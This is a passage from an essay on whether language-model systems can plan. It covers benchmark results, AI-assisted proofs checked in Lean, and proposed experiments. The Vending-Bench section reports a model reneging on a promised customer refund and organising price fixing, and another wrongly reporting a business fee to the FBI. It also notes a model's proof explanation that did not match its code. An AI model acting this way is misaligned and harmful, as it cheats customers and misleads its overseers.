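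A harness can also supply part of the method. Zeng and colleagues built one that works much like the Tycho agent: the model writes a program that simulates each game. This harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent without changing the model. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a specialised harness. ARC Prize observed it turning games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

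Those rules are a symbolic world model in LeCun's sense. They show a language model working out the effects of unfamiliar actions from its own experiments. They don't refute his claim about the physical world, because he already accepts that language models can do the kind of symbolic reasoning that suits a grid of coloured squares.

Thinking longer also reduced the need for experiments. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model finished games in fewer moves, as one would expect if the extra reasoning helped it choose better moves. However, it could still make bad moves and learn from them, because a wasted move in these games only lowers the score.

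Models can't have memorised solutions to the hidden games, but developers can train them on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first leading model developed after the benchmark's format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, although one can't tell from the scores what data Anthropic used.

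## What results on open-ended problems show

Research mathematics is a stricter test of original planning than the hidden games, whose designers know the solutions. No training text contains the solution to an unsolved problem. In autumn 2026, language models were central to two famous results: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Such problems are open-ended only in the actions they allow. Nobody can list all the possible actions, since a mathematician may invent a definition or borrow a method from a distant field. But the goal is fixed, and a program can check a finished proof.

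### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It can be stated using the von Mangoldt sum, which adds ln p for every power of a prime p up to a limit X. For X = 10, those powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.8. The sum stays close to X, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap between the sum and X never grows much faster than √X.

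According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 100 times over at each point, there can be at most ten points. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, which they can't do with whole numbers.

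Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the two got around this. Alpöge set the direction, combining two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, and found the right setting for them. This led the two to consider a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge calls this one of tens of surprising contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

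HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the work began on 6 October and that Alpöge tried several approaches before a combination of methods worked on 15 November. The proof of a more general hypothesis followed a day later. So Alpöge and Claude did not start with a complete plan, and they changed their approach as they learned what worked.

Claude's exact contribution is less clear. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge admits in a footnote that he isn't yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his description of them "might make zero sense". His note is good evidence that Claude supplied decisive steps, but weaker evidence of what those steps were.

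Anthropic had reported in August that Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but found a related result. Claude's later success with Alpöge suggests that his direction mattered, although the model may also have improved between the two attempts.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as code in Lean, because a written version would have filled more than 250,000 pages. The Lean code has 17,374,215 lines. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces, describes four checks:

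1. Experts had confirmed that Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matches Mathlib's statement exactly.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

The last check relies on a kernel, a small program that tests every inference against basic axioms. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. A mathematician named Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no added axiom that assumes the conclusion. The proof had taken six weeks to find, and one of his checkers accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

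The proof's length is weak evidence of how much planning it required. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that mathematicians soon compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

Lean also checks only the code, not what anyone writes about it. When OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof differed from the one in the accompanying paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. A model can therefore produce a correct proof and an explanation that doesn't match it.

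### The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to separate his planning from Claude's. Anthropic's October paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, describes a clearer case, in which an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same day, and that the company checked it in Lean a day later.

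Published papers would have been a poor guide to the answer, because hundreds of them assume the hypothesis. A few experts, including Ryan Williams of MIT, had publicly doubted it, but repeating the prevailing view would not have led a model to look for such an algorithm.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version counts the solutions of a formula:

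1. It turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of its strings. Multiplying the nodes' numbers together, and adding up the products over all possible strings, gives the count.
2. Direct addition would take exponential time. The algorithm instead rewrites the condition that two nodes agree on their shared string as an exact sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is cheap to calculate in its own order.
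3. It merges groups of nodes within each term and repeats the process on the smaller network.

Every further level of repetition reduces the exponent by a constant factor. For n variables, the running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the saving is tiny. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, the algorithm overtakes the best existing methods only at an estimated 2^8,600,000,000 variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible and supports many of the same kinds of results.

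The algorithm is strong evidence of original work, though it's useless to a dispatcher. A model had to find an exactly correct construction that specialists had missed for more than 25 years.

### What the companies have disclosed

The Lean code and Alpöge's four-page note on the Riemann hypothesis are public. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it trained that version, how many approaches failed or how much computing the search took, and it declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

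Both companies published their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Williams agreed to help review OpenAI's work, as did Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis. All three asked for the raw data in full, which OpenAI promised to release. In an interview reproduced in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that a person who solves a problem also shares their thought process, which is often worth more than the solution. OpenAI disclosed much less about a third result, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, withholding the whole 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it.

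The missing records matter for the question of planning because a finished proof doesn't show how many approaches the model tried. A model that finds a proof on its tenth approach has chosen its approaches well. If it needs ten million, its success is due mostly to computing power and the checker that rejected the failures.

Anthropic disclosed more about the August run, which went through 650 failed ideas, used about 60 subagents and produced 31 million tokens. Trying random combinations of known techniques would be very unlikely to succeed in so few attempts, so the model was probably good at judging which ideas were promising. But the run produced a lesser result than the Riemann hypothesis, and the later search may have been much larger.

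### What the mathematical results refute

These results are strong evidence that systems built on language models can carry out long, original work. Kambhampati's description of a memory that blends similar plans doesn't explain them well, because there was no finished proof or algorithm to retrieve. The models used known methods, as mathematicians do. Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Joining Stepanov's method to theta lifts looks like such a connection, although according to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough to tell yet how useful its ideas will be elsewhere.

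Companies may announce the problems that turn out to be easy for AI and keep quiet about the others. This is a fair concern about the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, since we can't tell from a list of successes how many attempts failed. It is much less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, people had been naming it as a milestone for decades.

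The results don't show that next-token prediction is enough. The companies also trained these models with rewards, and Lean could reject any faulty step. Suppose a model wrote 17.4 million lines, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected mistake. By LeCun's formula, the chance that every line was right would be about 1 in 35 million. The Lean proof is therefore evidence of what a model and a checker can do together. Nobody has shown that a base model could do the same, with or without Lean.

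The models also didn't have to avoid irreversible mistakes. A false lemma wastes time, but the mathematician can delete it. A model that proves theorems by trying hundreds of bad ideas could still be dangerous if it controlled a truck with only enough fuel for one crossing.

Anthropic reports that in August a team of Claude agents completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents had a plan to follow. They still had to divide the proof into statements, check one another's statements and prove them all. This is strong evidence that agents can sustain a long project when a checker catches their mistakes, but weaker evidence that they can devise a new approach.

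### Freelance projects judged by people

No program can check most paid work the way Lean checks proofs. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

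In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress was rapid despite the lack of an automatic checker, but the best agent still fell short of the freelancer on most projects.

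Mazeika and colleagues also recorded why the 2025 agents failed. A failed project could have several faults:

| Fault | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | about 46% |
| Incomplete work | about 36% |
| Damaged or unusable files | about 18% |
| Inconsistencies between parts of the work | about 15% |

Some agents delivered a few seconds of video when the client had asked for minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Many of these faults would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files, which suggests that the agents failed to check their own work at least as often as they chose a bad sequence of steps. Newer agents may fail for other reasons.

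The projects are less open-ended than they appear. Each has a brief written in advance, and the agent doesn't have to negotiate with the client or wait months to find out whether the design sold. A dispatcher trying to keep a customer would have to negotiate, then wait to see whether the customer stayed.

### A year of running a vending machine

In business simulations, decisions can also have delayed results. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) tests models on running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each task is easy, but a run can last more than 20 million tokens, and an order placed today may determine whether there is anything to sell next week.

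Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But some of its runs collapsed. In one, the model thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, decided the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such collapses and the model running out of room for earlier text. A false belief about the state of the business led to the later errors, much as earlier wrong totals led to new mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

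A second version of the test lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average. The model kept the business going but made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

Opus 4.6's methods are as informative as its final balance. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise the money in its account. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and in a version with competing machines it organised price fixing. The final balance is a definite test of success, but it leaves out the harm to the cheated customer, just as the delivery goal leaves out the parcel in the Seine. If models get better at planning to increase that balance, such behaviour could become more common. Simulated customers also can't do everything real ones might, such as sue, so a high score doesn't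 prove the strategy would work in a real business.

### Will skill in mathematics carry over?

When Alpöge announced his proof, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that there are still no level-5 autonomous cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Musk has billions of hours of training data. He also repeated his point that robots can't match an untrained child.

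One critic replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. That is roughly 100,000 waking hours, so the comparison with 20 hours is unfair, but a billion hours of driving data would still be 10,000 times as much. Another critic pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's reply is a good answer to Musk's claim of general superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether language models can plan, because driving and housework also depend on vision, movement and quick reactions. The proof does not contradict LeCun, since he already makes an exception for mathematics.

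Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. An exchange Peter Wildeford posted offers a small example in support. Claude put the chance of such an effort producing a proof within 40 days at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. But a single forecast is weak evidence, and human forecasters were also surprised. The rise in the *Remote Labor Index* also counts against the strongest form of Understanding AI's idea, since animation and architecture are very different from number theory.

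Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This would explain why mathematics came first without treating it as a special case. On his view, and contrary to what LeCun expects, these methods should also lead to robots that can do housework, because anyone can see whether a robot has emptied the dishwasher.

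How soon similar progress follows on practical tasks may depend on how easily attempts can be tested. A checker can reject a false proof in minutes without breaking anything. A robot has to empty the dishwasher in real time and may drop the plates, and a plan for a wedding can be tried only once. Developers can replace some of these trials with simulations, but simulations help only as far as they predict what would really happen, which is the ability LeCun says language models lack.

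## Experiments that would separate the positions

Almost everyone in this dispute can cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence, because pretraining, reward training, a mathematician's guidance and Lean all contributed to it. High scores on planning tests also have several possible explanations. The training data may contain the same kind of puzzle, and Gemini recognised half of Corrêa and colleagues' domains even under random names. Companies often don't disclose what they rewarded during training, and the software around a model can make it hard to tell which part produced the result.

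A more informative experiment changes one factor and keeps the others fixed. The table lists what each position seems to imply for five such experiments. Most entries are inferences from the arguments for each position, not forecasts its proponents have made.

| Experiment | Replace language models | Prediction is enough | Add search, checkers and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone or with reward | Sutton: reward wins even at large k. LeCun: no clear prediction | Prediction alone catches up at large k | Reward wins if the model already has the basic steps |
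| Written reasoning allowed or forbidden | Unwritten plans stay short at every size | Unwritten plans get longer with size | Unwritten plans stay short, written ones get much longer |
| Forecast, then act | Poor forecasts lead to poor choices | Forecasts are good, and choices follow them | Forecasts may be good, but choices need a checker |
| Language model or JEPA planner | JEPA needs less experience, especially in physical tasks | The language model does at least as well | A language model with search does at least as well |
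| Text up to a past date | Text alone yields no major discovery | Discoveries become more common as loss falls | Discoveries require a way to test ideas |

LeCun has no clear prediction for the first experiment because formal planning problems fall within his exception for symbols.

### Prediction alone or with reward

Researchers would train two copies of one base model with the same amount of compute. One copy continues next-token training on worked solutions to planning problems, while the other is trained by reinforcement learning on problems from the same set. A program then generates new planning domains, a classical planner confirms that the problems in them have solutions, and the plan validator VAL checks the models' plans.

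One experiment gives the same problems to two copies of a model, one trained only on prediction and the other also trained with reward. The reward-trained copy will probably do better when each copy gets one attempt. The positions differ over what happens when each gets many attempts and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the prediction-only copy catches up, reward training has mainly made an existing ability reliable. If it fails all 10,000 attempts at a problem that the other copy usually solves, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3 in 10,000, and reward training has done much more than make an existing ability reliable.

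Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar comparison with arithmetic word problems. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter network on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it further on problems with 11 to 14 operations, testing five ways to split a fixed training budget between next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

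On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, models did better when all or most of the training budget went to prediction rather than reward. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in training, giving reward a larger share of the budget helped, even when models had 128 attempts per problem. But combining the two beat reward alone on these longer problems by 10.8 percent. This favours the third position, at least for small networks and arithmetic.

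The study also suggests that a skill will be hard to extend to invented domains through reward training. Zhang and colleagues posed the same kind of problem in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. Reward training failed to extend the skill to a setting that appeared in at most 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. When two-operation problems in that setting made up 1 percent of the data, the skill extended even to problems with 20 operations. An invented domain has no examples in pretraining, although a large model can read the new rules in its prompt.

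The main confound is the text used to train the prediction-only copy. *CARL* (2026) reports that reward training beats supervised training on planning benchmarks and suggests two reasons. The benchmarks usually provide a finished plan without the reasoning behind it, and they provide only one plan even when several would work, so the model may memorise that plan. Neither problem is inherent in next-token prediction. A fair test would train the copy on step-by-step searches generated by a classical planner, because with searches from a reasoning model it would be imitating the results of reward training.

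*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) offers a template for the data. It trains on 40,000 problems from ten domains and tests on 250 problems from each of two other domains. But it starts from Qwen-3-1.7B, and outsiders can't tell which planning domains were in Qwen's pretraining data. Training a network from scratch would avoid this problem. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) shows how to control the text more tightly, since its staged and unified training use the same corpus of puzzles and differ in when the model is trained on it. Researchers could also start reward training from several points in a single pretraining run, as *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* did with bit strings, to find out how much next-token training has to come first.

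### Written reasoning allowed or forbidden

One experiment would have models of increasing size attempt puzzles that need a known number of steps, once with written reasoning and once answering immediately. LeCun and Kambhampati would both expect the immediate answers to fail on puzzles that need more than a few steps, so the result can't distinguish their positions. The experiment mainly tests the claim that better predictors plan internally.

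Xu and colleagues have run much of this experiment on path-star graphs. Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as their small transformer but could look only two steps further ahead without writing out the path first. Giving the small transformer more layers or attention heads didn't raise its limit. Models that wrote out the path first solved even the longest puzzles in the study, so the results don't show how their limit grows with size.

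Those results are evidence that planning without written steps does not improve rapidly as models get larger. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the ability to prepare for a later word improves more slowly with size than the ability to select that word. But training is a serious confound, because small transformers have learned much longer searches from a mixture of easy and hard graphs. A low limit may therefore reflect the examples a model saw rather than its size. A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same text and the same mixture of puzzles, then plot both limits against size.

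### Forecast, then act

One experiment would place the model in many small worlds with invented rules. In each world, it can try reversible moves before it pursues a goal, but some later moves cannot be undone. Before every move, the model gives the probability of each important result, including that it can still reach the goal.

A simple penalty for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a truck has fuel for one crossing and the model is about to leave Paris without the package, so the delivery will fail. The penalty is 0.81 if the model gives delivery a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 if it gives 0.1. A model that gives 0.1 and drives off anyway has made a good forecast but a bad choice, so researchers would score the choices separately, by the goals reached and the irreversible losses. If they counted only the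 losses, a model that never moved could look safe.

Experimenters should also ask the model to predict the results of moves it doesn't make, since an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can easily predict the results of the moves it does make. Some of the test worlds should include pictures of physical objects, because a purely symbolic game falls within LeCun's exception.

Asking for a forecast may change the choice, just as an instruction to set out the task first helped with the car-wash question. A second group of copies should therefore act without forecasting. The stated probabilities may also differ from whatever guides the model's actions, and if the model treats the scenario as a simulation, the losses may not affect its choices.

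Published work covers parts of this design. *ACPBench Hard* gives one score for knowing which actions are possible and another for complete plans, and the agents in *Tycho* and *As Expected?* compare their expectations with what happens. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident came close to separating forecasts from choices, but they used only one incident and no numerical forecasts.

### Language model or JEPA planner

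LeCun recommends both a different predictor and a search over possible actions. Comparing a chatbot with a robot planner would not separate the effects of these two changes, so a useful experiment needs to test an autoregressive predictor and a JEPA predictor, each with and without search. All four systems would learn from the same recordings of a task, such as pushing a block into place, and the researchers would count how many recordings each needs to reach a given success rate. The two systems that search would evaluate the same number of candidate plans.

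If JEPA needed far fewer recordings in both pairs, this would support LeCun's choice of predictor. If search helped both predictors and the choice of predictor made little difference, the results would favor adding search to language models.

"Equal experience" is hard to define. V-JEPA 2 was trained on internet video before any robot data, while language models start with a vast amount of text. Training everything from scratch would be fair in one sense, but it would remove the broad knowledge that defenders consider a language model's main advantage. Researchers would have to run the comparison both with and without this earlier training.

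*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared an autoregressive model with a diffusion model, which can fill in blanks in any order, on path-star puzzles. Both models used the same underlying network. Both could solve the puzzles, but the number of training examples the autoregressive model needed rose much faster as the graphs grew. The diffusion model had learned to fill in the path from the goal back to the centre. When both models had to write the path backwards, or name only the first step, they needed similar numbers of examples.

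The diffusion model's advantage therefore came from the order in which it could write. The researchers could see the difference by counting the examples each model needed, but not from the final scores alone. Trainin and colleagues also found that the autoregressive model needed many fewer examples when it learned to predict the puzzle's description as well as the answer. The result of a comparison with JEPA could depend on an equally small choice, so supporters of each method should tune their own system.

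### Text up to a past date

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of discovery, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'It's Soon'*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The test needs a strict cutoff because modern training data already contains the theory.

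Disguising the names isn't enough to rule out recognition. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent, about chance, with disguised ones. The exception was relativity, which it got right every time because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The test was small, with five episodes, two of them invented, but it suggests that most of the model's apparent judgement was recognition.

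Several groups have trained models on old books and newspapers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Random guessing gets about 25 percent of the questions right.

| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 |
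| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 |

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is close to the one Hassabis suggested. Its corpus has 54 billion tokens, about 1/280 of the pretraining text for the largest K2-Horizon model. Royal Society papers make up 0.13 percent of it. The corpus is in English, whereas Einstein published mainly in German. The researchers tested the model's grasp of language and found that it assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events. Neither test measured whether the model could extend physics.

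Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. This goes beyond the training text, but a one-character change is weak evidence of invention. Modern models with the same design did far better, as one would expect, because they were trained on web text that includes code.

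Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on historical text is difficult. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and Claude judged its answers during later training. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's training answers to words from the historical source and a short list of common ones, but Claude Opus still wrote the first thousand questions. The prompt can also give away part of the answer. Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new theory, but a model asked for one can skip that step.

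If a model trained only on historical text failed this test, the result would mean little for now. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 planning tasks. A success would be strong evidence of discovery if no later text had leaked into the training data. Researchers would need to repeat the test before and after reward training, and with and without search, to show what produced the success.

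A more practical version uses a recent training cutoff. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. Some proposals exactly matched results published after the models' cutoffs. Models produced more of these matches when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. When many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably remain unseen, and a well-calibrated model leaves more probability for those.

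False proposals must count too. If a share γ of a model's plausible new proposals is true, the ratio of discoveries to errors is γ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.1, the model makes nine false proposals for each discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues provide evidence that human data doesn't confine a model to what people already know. But naming a promising material takes only one good guess, whereas Einstein spent years choosing which ideas to pursue before he found general relativity.

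### What would change their minds?

The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying of a system that passes the 1911 test, "if yes, it's AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A pass wouldn't necessarily be evidence that next-token prediction is enough on its own, because he expects to need planning like AlphaGo's combined with large models such as Gemini, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

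In January, Demis Hassabis said general intelligence would require a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics, not the solution of an existing problem, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet his standard. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, quotes those remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and accepts their definition of general intelligence, which also covers great art and physical skill. Marcus expects nobody to meet it this decade. He and Hassabis therefore share a standard for general intelligence, but not one for planning.

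Neither LeCun nor Sutton appears to have named a result that would change his mind. LeCun's forecast for 2027 is about what other researchers will believe. A language model that could do chores through a household robot as well as a ten-year-old would contradict what he has said, but he could reply that a system with cameras and search is no longer a "pure" language model. No test score could refute Sutton's view that predicting the next token isn't a real goal.

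Kambhampati and his colleagues changed their description of the models after o1 did well on their test, though they hadn't said beforehand what score would lead them to do so. No score could answer their remaining objection, that a model's plans come without a guarantee of correctness.

Supporters of next-token prediction aren't specific either. Sutskever's and Yudkowsky's arguments are about what very good prediction requires, so they can blame any failure on a predictor that isn't good enough yet. Pachocki gives a range of loss values at which he expects new abilities but can't say which abilities.

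Yue and colleagues' claim is easier to test. If current reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a trained model shouldn't solve problems that its base model can't solve in a very large number of attempts. Sun and colleagues' results on robot-sorting puzzles are already evidence against a general version of that claim, and the comparison on invented planning domains would show whether planning is also an exception.
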